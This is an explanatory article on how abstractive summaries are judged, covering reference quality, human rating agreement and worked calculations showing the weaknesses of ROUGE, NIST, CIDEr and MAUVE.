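# How reliable are ROUGE, CIDEr, NIST and MAUVE for judging abstractive summaries?

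## How summaries are scored and how a score is checked against people

Automatic summarisation means having a computer shorten a document while keeping its most important content. To compare systems (models or other methods that produce summaries), researchers run them on the same documents, called the test set, and judge the summaries. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, the great majority of papers in the field rely on automatic scores alone, according to *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). Such a score, called a metric, usually compares each summary with a reference summary, which is one that a person wrote for the same document.

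ROUGE, long the default metric in summarisation, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a summary shares with its references. NIST, made for machine translation, also counts shared n-grams but gives more weight to rarer ones. CIDEr, made for image captions, weights shared n-grams by rarity in a different way. MAUVE, made for open-ended text such as story continuations, measures how much one collection of texts differs from another, so it doesn't score individual summaries.

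All four need human writing to compare with, and researchers test them against human judgement. Both vary more than a newcomer might expect.

### Extracts and abstracts

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new wording. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, give the example of a news story about the old Yankee Stadium sign, whose letters "failed to find a buyer at an auction at Sotheby's on Wednesday". An extractive system could copy that sentence whole. One person the researchers asked for a summary wrote, "An auction for the lights from Yankee Stadium failed to produce any bids". This version calls the letters lights and replaces "find a buyer" with "produce any bids". The fact is the same, but a program that matches words finds no match in those places.

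People mostly write abstractive summaries. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) notes that they do not normally lift sentences from the text. Machines vary in how much they copy, and the difference from people is one of degree. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared summaries by freelance writers with those by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI language model. About 92% of the words in the model's summaries also appeared in the article, against 81% for the writers. The copied stretches averaged 12.1 words in the model's summaries and 2.1 in the writers'.

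Two careful people rarely write the same summary, because they disagree about what matters. Kryściński and colleagues had people summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences. On average, at least one of five people highlighted 5.4 sentences per article, three or more agreed on 0.6, and all five agreed on 0.03. When the researchers also supplied three questions for the summary to answer, the number on which three or more agreed rose to 1.4, so much of the disagreement came from how vague the instruction to summarise was.

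Wording varies as well. Nenkova and colleagues compared six summaries of an industrial espionage case, all reporting that a manager called Lopez had left General Motors for Volkswagen. One writer said that VW hired him, another that it recruited him, and a third that he "moved to VW overnight". New writers also keep adding new facts. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) counted 34 to 40 distinct pieces of content across four 100-word summaries of the same material, and about 60 across ten. A system can therefore write a good summary that has little in common with any one reference.

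### Where references come from

The older test sets used reference summaries commissioned for the evaluation. For the Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations in the 2000s, a person read a set of documents and wrote a 100-word summary of it. Nenkova and Passonneau report that in 2003 the organisers provided four such summaries for each of 30 document sets.

Neural networks need far more examples than that, so researchers scraped them from news sites. The CNN/DailyMail dataset pairs each article with the bullet-point highlights published with it. XSum pairs each BBC article with the bolded sentence or sentences at the top. Each dataset holds hundreds of thousands of summaries and has defects caused by the scraping. The CNN/DailyMail summaries are separate bullet points joined into a paragraph, and some of the bullets advertise other articles. Kryściński and colleagues found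 links, placeholder text, leftover web code and similar noise in about 4% of the test set's references.

In *SummEval*, a collection of human ratings that later studies of metrics use heavily, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts score CNN/DailyMail references alongside machine summaries. The references averaged 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for summaries that copied the first three sentences of the article. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also found that raters preferred the first three sentences to the reference.

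XSum has a different problem. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) explains that XSum's builders removed the first sentence of each article and used it as the reference. The reference can therefore contain facts that the remaining text lacks. This is probably one reason raters working for Zhang and colleagues judged XSum references faithful to the article only 37% of the time.

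Zhang and colleagues obtained better references by paying freelancers $4 for each summary of around 50 words, which took 12 to 15 minutes to write. Raters gave these 4.39 for coherence, against 3.59 for the scraped references. Poor references are also mainly a problem with scraped news. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used five datasets that include very long, technical and multilingual documents, and raters ranked the human reference above each of five current language models in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Low overlap with a reference counts against a summary only if the reference is good, so the references in each dataset have to be checked.

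### Three ways to ask people

The commonest method is a rating from 1 to 5. Fabbri and colleagues used four dimensions that have since become customary:

- Coherence: the sentences build into an organised whole.
- Consistency: the source supports every statement in the summary. Other papers call this faithfulness.
- Fluency: each sentence is grammatical and readable.
- Relevance: the summary contains the important content and leaves out the rest.

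Five crowd workers and three experts rated summaries from 16 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Two of the experts had written conference papers about summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

A second method counts facts instead of asking raters for an overall impression. Annotators first split the reference into small facts, called content units, and raters then mark which ones the summary conveys. A unit counts if a reader can infer it from the summary, even if the wording differs. In an example from Bhandari and colleagues, the reference for a football report has 13 units, including that Bayern Munich beat Porto, won 6–1 and reached the semi-finals. Crowd workers found seven of the 13 in a machine summary, or 54%.

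The original version of this method, the Pyramid, uses several references and weights each unit by the number of them that contain it. For example, Lopez's move to Volkswagen appeared in all six references and has weight 6, while the date of the move appeared in three and has weight 3. A summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total that the same number of units could reach. The simpler count that Bhandari and colleagues used measures only how much of the reference a summary covers, so adding a false sentence at the end would not lower the score.

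In the third method, people choose between summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had raters pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Goyal and colleagues asked people to pick the best and worst of three summaries of a news article, and deliberately did not define quality. *QAPyramid* (2024), a paper on counting content units, notes that pairwise choice has become a standard way to compare language models.

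These methods can give conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had the same pool of crowd workers rate 12 systems in several ways. Ratings made against the article correlated at −0.25 with ratings made against the reference, though both were supposed to measure the summary's content. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one rises as the other falls.) Ratings made against the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who had not seen the article, and at 0.88 with the length of the summary. Many raters who were asked how well a summary covered an article seem to have mostly reported which kind of text they liked.

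### How far raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) follows the custom of calling agreement moderate from 0.667 and strong from 0.8.

Alpha is much stricter than a plain percentage of agreement because it discounts agreement expected by chance. Raters will often agree by chance if most summaries receive the same mark. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of documents with tables, all three raters gave identical scores in 69% to 75% of cases, but alpha was only 0.48 to 0.60.

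| What raters did | Study | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers scored four dimensions from 1 to 5 | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.49 |
| Experts did the same, first round | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.41 |
| Experts did the same, second round | Fabbri and colleagues | 0.71 |
| Crowd workers marked content units | Bhandari and colleagues | 0.66 |
| Crowd workers marked content units | Liu, Fabbri and colleagues | 0.75 |
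| The same pool scored summaries from 1 to 5 | Liu, Fabbri and colleagues | 0.22–0.35 |
| Freelancers chose the summary with more facts | Zhang and colleagues | 0.32 |
| Freelancers chose the better summary overall | Zhang and colleagues | 0.07 |

Two of the higher figures overstate agreement. In the second round, Fabbri's experts revisited their largest disagreements and could see one another's scores, so 0.71 does not measure independent agreement. Bhandari and colleagues calculated 0.66 after removing the worker who most often contradicted the majority on each document, which almost guarantees a higher alpha. The comparison within the study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues is better controlled because the workers came from the same pool. People agree much more on whether a fact is present than on how good a summary is.

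Low agreement on overall preference may reflect differences in taste rather than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters had consistent preferences that differed from one another's. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, raters unanimously chose the winning system, a version of GPT-3, for fewer than 30% of articles. Raters who get training and feedback can come close to the researchers' own standard. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, such raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

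Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores from experts and from crowd workers and found almost no correlation between the two groups. For example, one machine summary about a palace guard contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". Experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but the maximum 5 for consistency, because its facts were right. Crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, which suggests they may not have separated the two dimensions.

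Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the same ratings and found that the crowd workers agreed with one another, so their scores were not noise. One worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. But the crowd's average correlated with the experts' average at only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the dimension. Which system had written the summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores and about 1% in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The crowd's scores varied with the article instead.

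Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The comparison also covers only one dataset, and only the experts had a second round. Still, ratings that do not distinguish between systems cannot be used to rank them.

### Correlating a metric with people

To check a metric, researchers run it on summaries that people have already rated and correlate its scores with the human scores. Bhandari and colleagues define two levels of correlation. For a summary-level correlation, researchers correlate the metric and human scores across all the systems' summaries of each document, then average the results over all documents. For a system-level correlation, they average each system's metric scores and human scores over all documents, then correlate the two sets of averages.

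System-level and summary-level correlations can differ widely. Suppose a metric compares two systems on 100 documents, scoring the better summary higher on 60 and the worse one higher on 40, by similar margins. The system-level correlation will be perfect because the averages come out in the right order, but the summary-level correlation will be only (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.2. A developer could use such a metric to choose between the systems, but it would be a poor tool for finding individual bad summaries.

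The 0.2 is an average of Kendall's tau, the correlation that most of these studies report. Tau looks only at order. Take every possible pair of systems, count the pairs that metric and people put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders and divide by the number of pairs (ties need a small correction). Four systems make six pairs. If people rank them A, B, C, D and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D, the two agree on five pairs and differ on one, B against C:

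tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

With so few systems, swapping one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The 16 systems in *SummEval* make 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.5 means 90 pairs are in the same order and 30 are reversed. Random ordering would give a tau of 0 on average. Some studies instead use Pearson's correlation, which also accounts for how far apart the scores are.

### Stable, in agreement, or valid

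A metric can be checked for stability, agreement with people, and validity. A good correlation with human judgments shows only agreement, though people often take it as evidence of all three. A stable score would rank the systems in the same order on another hundred documents or with another copy of the software. Agreement depends on which people judged the summaries and what they had to do. A valid score measures what its user wants to know, which for an editor may be whether a summary is accurate, and for a developer whether this month's model beats last month's.

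Word count is a stable score that can agree with human ratings, yet it doesn't measure whether a summary gets its facts right. Anyone who counts again gets the same number. In the study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, its correlation with human ratings was 0.88 when people judged summaries against the article and −0.55 when they judged them against the reference.

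## What ROUGE, NIST and CIDEr count

ROUGE, NIST and CIDEr compare strings of words, so their formulas settle in advance which differences between two summaries can affect the score. Suppose a person has summarised a news story as "the court blocked the new law", and two systems produce these summaries:

- Summary A: "the court backed the new law"
- Summary B: "judges halted the legislation"

All three metrics score the false Summary A far above the true Summary B, because A shares five of its six words with the reference and B shares only "the".

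### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 as a family of related scores. The simplest, ROUGE-N, is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the summary. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, the paper that introduced that metric, set out the ROUGE formulas as well. With one reference, ROUGE-N is:

ROUGE-N recall = n-grams shared with the reference / n-grams in the reference

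The number of matches for an n-gram is the smaller of its counts in the two texts. The reference and Summary A both contain "the" twice, which gives two matches.

Recall alone favours long summaries. "The court backed then blocked the new law" contains every word of the reference and has a recall of 1, although it reports something the reference doesn't. Researchers therefore usually combine recall with precision, which is the share of the summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

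F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For single words, Summary A has a recall and a precision of 5/6, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.83. Summary B matches one of the reference's six words and has four words of its own. Its recall is 1/6, its precision 1/4 and its F1 0.20. (The longer sentence with both verbs gets 0.86, slightly more than A.)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. The reference has five: "the court", "court blocked", "blocked the", "the new" and "new law". Summary A also has five, but its one wrong verb changes two of them, so three match and it scores 3/5 = 0.60. Summary B has no matching pairs and scores 0.

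ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For Summary A, this is the five words "the court … the new law". Dividing the number of words in the series by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. With recall and precision weighted equally, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.20, the same as on ROUGE-1. Some versions give recall more weight through a parameter called beta. Vedantam and colleagues used a beta of 2, which lowers B's score to 0.18 and does not change A's.

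The three versions differ most when the words are right and the order is wrong. "The new law blocked the court" is nonsense, but it uses exactly the reference's words:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the court backed the new law" | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| "judges halted the legislation" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "the new law blocked the court" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words, which is meant to make it sensitive to word order. Yet swapping the subject and object can lower the score less than changing one verb. If the reference is "Yesterday the dog bit the man", the summary "Yesterday the man bit the dog" keeps four of the five pairs, while "Yesterday the dog chased the man" keeps three.

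The same problem occurs in longer text. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) use a two-sentence reference about the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate keeps most of the wording but says the astronauts went to Mars and collected Martian samples. Another describes the Moon landing correctly in different words. If words are split at spaces and punctuation is removed, ROUGE-1 F1 is about 0.68 for the Mars version and 0.42 for the correct one.

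Rudd and colleagues recommend using several well-written references for each item, so that a correct paraphrase has more chances to match. How much this helps depends partly on how the software combines the references. The ROUGE-N formula above adds up the matches with every reference and divides by the total number of n-grams in all of them. A common alternative is to score the summary against each reference separately and keep the highest score.

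Suppose a second person had summarised the court story as "judges suspended the legislation". Summary B matches three of these four words, and Summary A matches one. With pooling, B's recall is (1 + 3) / (6 + 4) = 0.40 and A's is (5 + 1) / (6 + 4) = 0.60. If only the better-matching reference counts, B gets 0.75 and A gets 0.83. The extra reference makes the gap much smaller under either rule, but A stays ahead because it still matches one reference almost word for word.

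A summary's ROUGE score depends only on the summary and its own references. Adding another document to the test set can change a system's average but not the score of a summary already there. NIST and CIDEr take their weights from the whole test set, so adding a document can change the scores of existing summaries.

### NIST

NIST is named after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which built it to replace BLEU, IBM's metric for machine translation. *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002) explains the changes.

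BLEU calculates precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, then takes their geometric mean, which involves multiplying them. Summary A has precisions of 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0. It shares no four-word run with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0 unless the software adjusts for this. NIST adds the results for different lengths, so a zero for one length doesn't make the whole score 0.

NIST also gives each matching n-gram a weight that depends on how informative it is. Doddington's reasoning was that a rarer n-gram conveys more, and that a system would gain less by filling its output with phrases likely to match anyway. The weight is:

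Info(w1 … wn) = log2 (occurrences of w1 … wn−1 / occurrences of w1 … wn)

NIST takes both counts from all the references in the test set. For a single word, the numerator is the total number of words in those references. For a longer n-gram, the weight measures how hard it is to guess the last word from the ones before it. If "new" is always followed by "law", then "law" adds no information and the weight of "new law" is zero.

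The full score is:

NIST = length penalty × sum, for n = 1 to 5, of (total weight of matching n-grams / number of n-grams in the summary)

Take the court sentence as the only reference. It has six words, two of them "the". The weight of "the" is log2(6/2) = 1.58, and each of the other words has a weight of log2(6/1) = 2.58. For single words, Summary A therefore scores:

(2 × 1.58 + 3 × 2.58) / 6 = 1.82

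Among the word pairs, "the court" and "the new" each have a weight of log2(2/1) = 1, because "the" occurs twice and is followed by a different word each time. "New law" has a weight of log2(1/1) = 0. Together, the word pairs add 2/5 = 0.40. The only matching three-word run, "the new law", also has a weight of zero, and no run of four or more words matches. Summary A's total is 2.22.

A copy of the reference would score 2.65, which is 0.43 more than A. The difference is the weight of the missing word "blocked" divided by six. "Court", "new" and "law" have the same weight as "blocked" because each occurs once. The formula can't account for the fact that the verb decides whether the sentence is true.

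The length penalty applies only to summaries shorter than the reference:

length penalty = exp (β × ln²(summary length / reference length))

Doddington chose β (about −4.2) so that the penalty would halve the score of a text two-thirds as long as the average reference. Small differences in length have little effect. A text 90% as long keeps about 95% of its score, compared with about 89% under BLEU. Summary B earns 1.58/4 = 0.40 for "the", but it has four words to the reference's six, so its score is halved to 0.20.

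Doddington tested NIST's weights on translation by comparing weighted and unweighted counts on output from six commercial systems that had translated 80 Chinese documents into English. The test used the F-ratio, which divides the variance between systems by the variance within each system's scores. A higher ratio means the systems are more clearly separated. Weighting raised the ratio from 99 to 149 for single words. For three-word runs, it lowered the ratio from 46 to 40, and the correlation with human ratings of how well the translation conveyed the meaning fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Doddington suspected that the references contained too little text to estimate the weights of longer runs properly.

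This test used eight reference translations of each document. A typical collection for testing summarisation metrics might have 100 documents with one 50-word reference each, or 5,000 words in total. If the translation references were too small a sample, the summary references are an even smaller one.

### CIDEr

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr for captions that describe photographs and cartoon scenes. They wanted to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people would describe the image, so they collected 50 descriptions of each image. Their human judges saw one of these descriptions and two candidate captions, and picked the candidate more similar to the description rather than the better one. The researchers found that when people chose the better of two captions, they often preferred the longer one, even if few people would have written it.

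This matters for summaries because they usually have a single reference, and one person's summary can't show which wording or content most people would choose. In a pilot study with captions, ROUGE-1's agreement with the judges rose from 63% with one reference to 77% with five. Both ROUGE-1 and CIDEr's single-word version kept improving up to about 50 references.

CIDEr weights each n-gram by its inverse document frequency, which is larger for n-grams found in fewer documents:

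weight = share of the text's n-grams × ln (number of documents / number of documents whose references contain the n-gram)

CIDEr gives a word a weight of ln 1 = 0 if it appears in the references for every document, and the highest weight if it appears in the references for only one. In captioning, each image counts as a document. CIDEr counts the documents whose references contain a phrase, whereas NIST counts every occurrence of the phrase.

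The metric then makes a list of weights for the summary and another for the reference, and calculates the cosine similarity between them:

similarity = sum of (summary weight × reference weight) / (size of summary list × size of reference list)

The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no weighted n-gram in common. An n-gram that appears in only one of the two texts makes that text's list larger and so lowers the score. CIDEr averages the similarity over all references, then over n-gram lengths from one to four words.

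Scoring the court story requires at least one more document in the test set. Suppose that document's reference is "the storm closed the airport". "The" is in both references, so its weight is 0. All other words in the two references have a weight of ln 2, and so does "backed", for a reason explained below. Summary A has four weighted words (court, backed, new, law), three of which match the reference's four (court, blocked, new, law), so its similarity for single words is 3/4 = 0.75. For runs of two, three and four words, its similarity is 0.60, 0.25 and 0. The full score is the average of these four values, 0.40. Summary B matched only "the", so it scores 0.

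The rarity weights help on captions, since CIDEr's agreement with the judges fell significantly when Vedantam and colleagues removed them. But a rare word isn't always the one that matters. *Is My Automatic Audio Captioning System So Bad?* (Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier, 2022) gives an example in which the reference captions for a sound recording describe a man, or in one case a person, speaking while a goat bleats. "A man speaks and a sheep bleats" scored 0.34, while "a woman speaks and a goat bleats" scored 1.26, though each has one error. These scores average CIDEr with another metric, SPICE, which lies between 0 and 1.

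With the woman as the speaker, changing "sheep" to "goat" raised the combined score from 0.19 to 1.26. SPICE accounts for at most half a point of that rise, so most of it must come from CIDEr.

### The changes in CIDEr-D

A system trained to get a high CIDEr score could exploit the formula, for instance by repeating words it is confident about. Take Summary A and add three of its correct words again: "the court backed the new law court new law". The repetition makes the wrong verb a smaller part of the whole, and the single-word similarity rises from 0.75 to 0.83. To prevent this, Vedantam and colleagues proposed a version called CIDEr-D, with three changes:

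- It no longer reduces words to their stems. The original treats "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" as the same word, so a caption could use the wrong form at no cost.
- It ignores repetitions beyond the number in the reference when it adds up the matches, though they still enlarge the summary's list. The padded summary falls to 0.42.
- It multiplies the similarity by a penalty for any difference in length: exp (−difference² / 72), with the difference measured in words. The 72 is 2σ², with σ set to 6. This brings the padded summary down to 0.37.

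CIDEr-D also multiplies the result by 10 to bring it closer to the range of other metrics. Its rankings correlated at 0.94 with those of the original CIDEr. Chen, Fang and colleagues adopted CIDEr-D for a public server that scores image captions (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015), and it became the usual version. Software often calls it CIDEr.

The length penalty causes problems for summaries because it depends on the difference in word count, regardless of how long the texts are. Captions in the two collections that Vedantam and colleagues built averaged 9 to 11 words, so a 12-word difference would mean that one caption was more than twice as long as the other. For a 50-word summary, a 12-word difference is ordinary, but the summary still keeps only exp(−144/72) = 14% of its score. With a 20-word difference, it keeps 0.4%. NIST's penalty depends on the ratio of the lengths, so a 38-word summary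 with a 50-word reference would keep about 73%.

*CIDEr-R* (2021) makes the same criticism, that the penalty works only when sentences are short and similar in length. It proposes separate penalties for repetition and length, with a more tolerant length penalty. On paragraph-length summaries, ordinary CIDEr-D largely measures whether the summary matches the reference's word count.

Researchers do apply CIDEr to summaries. The software that accompanies *SummEval*, Yale-LILY's *summ_eval*, includes it among the metrics it offers.

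### How other documents change the score

Labbé and colleagues point out that a caption's CIDEr score depends on the references for every other item in the collection. The same is true of NIST. The effect is easiest to see in a tiny test set, like the one in the table below. Both summaries and the reference for the court story stay the same throughout. The only differences are whether the test set has a second document and what that document's reference says.

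| Reference for the second document | NIST, A | NIST, B | CIDEr, A | CIDEr, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second document | 2.22 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "the storm closed the airport" | 3.02 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "the new airport closed" | 2.96 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0 |

With only one document, every n-gram in the reference occurs in all the documents, so each weight is ln(1/1) = 0. The CIDEr formula then divides zero by zero, and the software returns a score of zero, even for a perfect copy. Vedantam warns users about this in the instructions for the original code.

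Once the airport reference contains the word "new", that word is in both documents and loses its CIDEr weight. Summary A then has three weighted words, two of which match, so its single-word similarity drops from 0.75 to 0.67. The phrase "the new" also loses its weight. Together, these effects of changing the airport reference lower Summary A's full score from 0.40 to 0.35.

Such a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems summarised the court story as "new tax law" and "court reviews tax law". Both summaries are poor, and each shares two separate words with the reference. With the storm sentence as the second reference, CIDEr is 0.144 for "new tax law" and 0.125 for "court reviews tax law". With "the new airport closed" instead, the scores are 0.102 and 0.144, so the second system scores higher. The ranking also reverses under CIDEr-D.

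Much of the change in the NIST scores is a change of scale. The storm sentence raises the total number of words from 6 to 11, so the weight of a word that occurs once rises from 2.58 to 3.46. Summary A's score rises from 2.22 to 3.02, but the score of a perfect copy of the reference also rises, from 2.65 to 3.59, so A gets 84% of the copy's score both times. NIST has no fixed upper limit, so a score of 3 from one test set can't be compared with a score of 3 from another.

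The weights of longer n-grams change too. In the first two rows of the table, "new law" and "the new law" have a weight of 0 because each preceding word or phrase occurs only once. When the airport sentence adds "new" followed by a different word, both weights rise to 1. According to Doddington, longer n-grams often had no weight even in the translation test. Setting a minimum weight for them had almost no effect on the metric's performance, which suggests that its performance depended mostly on single words.

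Large test sets reduce these effects. If 250 of 1,000 references contain "new" and another is edited to include it, the CIDEr weight of "new" changes by only 0.004. Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU and NIST with 124 human evaluations of machine translation and found that the scores followed human judgement closely when the dataset was the same or was large enough. Systems scored on the same documents also share weights, so comparisons between them are at least consistent.

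A hundred documents, as in *SummEval*, are probably enough to give common words sensible weights, but too few for longer n-grams. Most four-word sequences will occur in the references for only one document, so these all get the same weight, ln 100 = 4.6, whether they contain a minister's name or a stock phrase.

Some researchers unintentionally use far smaller collections. Nazar, Sikka and Treude (2025), in *DPS*, generated descriptions of program code and compared them with descriptions by people. They scored each generated description with the single-text NIST function in NLTK, a widely used Python library, and averaged the scores. The function counts n-grams only in the references it receives, so the weights for each description came from one short human text.

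In that situation the score depends on the length of the reference. A word that occurs once in a reference of L words has a weight of log2 L, so doubling the length adds one point to the word's weight. Nazar and colleagues reported average scores from 5.5 to 8.5 for ten software projects. Some of this spread may come from differences in how much people wrote. Scoring all the descriptions together would have given them one set of weights, with no extra work.

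### Words that appear in no reference

An abstractive summary often contains a word that isn't in any reference in the test set. NIST counts the word in the summary's length but gives it no credit, as with any other unmatched word. CIDEr includes the word in the summary's list, so it must have a weight, but the formula for that weight divides by the number of documents whose references contain the word, which is zero.

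Standard code avoids this by treating the word as if it occurred in one document, as noted in a comment in the version of CIDEr in RL4LMs, a library for training language models. One is the lowest possible count, so the word gets the highest possible weight, which is why "backed" had a weight of ln 2 in the calculation above.

Two documents are too few to show the effect, because every word has either that weight or zero. Suppose instead that the test set has 1,000 documents and that we also score a third summary, "the court halted the new law", which is true. "The" appears in the references for all 1,000 documents, "new" in 250, "court" and "law" in 100 each, "blocked" and "backed" in 20 each, and "halted" in none. "Blocked" and "backed" then each have a weight of 3.91, and "halted" has a weight of 6.91.

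The two summaries match the reference in the same places, but the higher weight of "halted" makes the true summary's list larger, which lowers its similarity. For single words, the similarity is 0.45 for the false summary, which uses "backed", and 0.31 for the true one. If 20 other journalists had written "halted" about other stories, the true summary would also have scored 0.45.

Unknown words should arguably have some weight. If they had none, the summary with "halted" would score 0.67, and a system could add invented names or facts to a summary without losing any similarity, as long as no reference mentioned them. The code can't distinguish an invented fact from a synonym, so it has to penalize both equally, and it does so as heavily as the formula allows. A ten-word caption in plain language will contain few unknown words, but a news or medical summary in fresh wording will contain more,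 especially if the test set is small.

### Weights from a larger corpus

The obvious remedy is to calculate the weights once, from a large collection of text, and use them for every test set. A summary's score would then stay the same when other documents are added or removed, and a single document could have a CIDEr score above zero. Vedantam's code includes this option for scoring one or a few images, with weights from the captions in the COCO validation set. Users can also supply document counts from their own collection.

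The COCO set is large, with about 202,500 captions for 40,504 images, but it is a poor match for news. Chen and colleagues told caption writers not to give people proper names or describe past or future events. The names of most politicians, companies and countries will therefore be missing from the counts and get the maximum weight, ln 40,504 = 10.6. Spelling mistakes and legal terms that nobody uses to describe a photograph will get the same weight. Other words may be counted mainly in a different sense from the one used in news, as with "court", which probably appears mostly in captions for pictures of tennis.

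Despite this, some general tools use the weights. OpenDCAI's *CiderSampleEvaluator*, which compares generated text with reference text, uses the COCO weights by default, according to its documentation (2025). A user who scores summaries without changing that setting gets stable scores, but with weights based on how people describe photographs.

Weights from a large collection of news summaries would suit news better. The closest test of this idea is in translation, where Doddington replaced NIST's usual weights with weights from two large collections of English news. The correlation with human ratings barely changed, rising from 0.993 to 0.995 for meaning and from 0.987 to 0.988 for fluency. These differences mean little with only six systems. The F-ratio fell from 147 to 122, so the new weights separated the systems less clearly. For three-word runs, the correlation with ratings for meaning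 rose from 0.85 to 0.92, but runs of four and five words did worse. Doddington thought even these collections might be too small for runs of more than three words, particularly as their topics differed from those of the translated documents.

That experiment began with a reasonably large set of references, so it is weak evidence about a test set of ten summaries, where fixed weights should help much more. Fixed weights would also let two teams compare NIST scores on the documents they both scored, even if one team had left others out, provided both used the same file of weights.

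No set of fixed, positive weights can put Summary B ahead of Summary A in NIST. The two occurrences of "the" in A contribute a third of that word's weight to A's score, while the single occurrence in B contributes a quarter, which the length penalty reduces to an eighth. A's other matches can only add to its lead.

The weights also don't separate synonyms from contradictions. If "blocked", "backed" and "halted" appear in the same number of documents in the fixed counts, the false summary with "backed" and the true one with "halted" have the same CIDEr score, 0.45 for single words with the weights used above. Raising the weight of all three verbs to 6.91, to make the verb matter more, would lower both scores to 0.21.

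## What MAUVE compares, and how many summaries it needs

MAUVE measures how closely a set of machine-written texts, taken together, resembles a sample of human writing, whereas ROUGE, NIST and CIDEr compare each summary with its own reference. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed MAUVE for open-ended generation, where a model continues a short opening. People could continue the same opening in many ways, so overlap with any one human continuation is weak evidence of quality.

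A collection can fail by containing text that people almost never write, such as one sentence repeated to the end of the page, or by lacking kinds of text that people do write. A system that printed the same excellent summary for every document would fail in the second way, and its MAUVE score would be low.

### From texts to a score

The calculation has five steps:

1. A language model, by default GPT-2 Large, converts each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is the model's internal state after the last token (a word or part of a word).
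2. The k-means algorithm sorts all the embeddings, human and machine together, into k clusters of similar texts.
3. The program calculates what share of the human texts and what share of the machine texts fall in each cluster. This gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the machine texts.
4. It compares P and Q with a mixture of the two, repeats this for many mixing proportions and plots the results as a curve.
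5. The area under the curve is the score. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the collections are more alike.

The comparison in step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two histograms are identical and grows as they move apart:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

KL(P | R) = sum over clusters of P × ln (P / R)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of the mixture R. Comparing P directly with Q would give an infinite result whenever a cluster held human texts but no machine texts, and the mixture avoids this. Each value of λ gives one point on the curve:

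x = exp (−5 × KL(Q | R)) and y = exp (−5 × KL(P | R))

The 5 is a scaling constant. Pillutla and colleagues found that it gave readable scores for both good and bad text, and that other values changed the scores but not the systems' ranking.

Suppose there are 100 human and 100 machine summaries, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. The first cluster holds 75 of the human summaries and 25 of the machine's, and the second holds the rest. An equal mixture has half its weight in each cluster, so:

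KL(P | R) = 0.75 × ln (0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × ln (0.25 / 0.5) = 0.131

KL(Q | R) is the same by symmetry, so both coordinates are exp(−5 × 0.131) = 0.52. The point moves towards (1, 0.06) as the mixture shifts towards the machine summaries, and towards (0.06, 1) as it shifts towards the human ones. The MAUVE score is the area under the whole curve, which is 0.56. If the two histograms were identical, every point would be at (1, 1) and the score would be 1.

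### How the number of clusters affects the score

With only one cluster, both histograms have all their weight in the same place, so the score is 1 whatever the texts are like.

At the other extreme, every text has a cluster to itself. No cluster then contains both human and machine texts. In the clusters with human texts, the mixture R is simply λP, so KL(P | R) = −ln λ. In the same way, KL(Q | R) = −ln (1 − λ). The points on the curve are ((1 − λ)⁵, λ⁵), and the area beneath them is:

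(5! × 5!) / 10! = 1/252 ≈ 0.004

The score would be this low even if the same people had written both sets.

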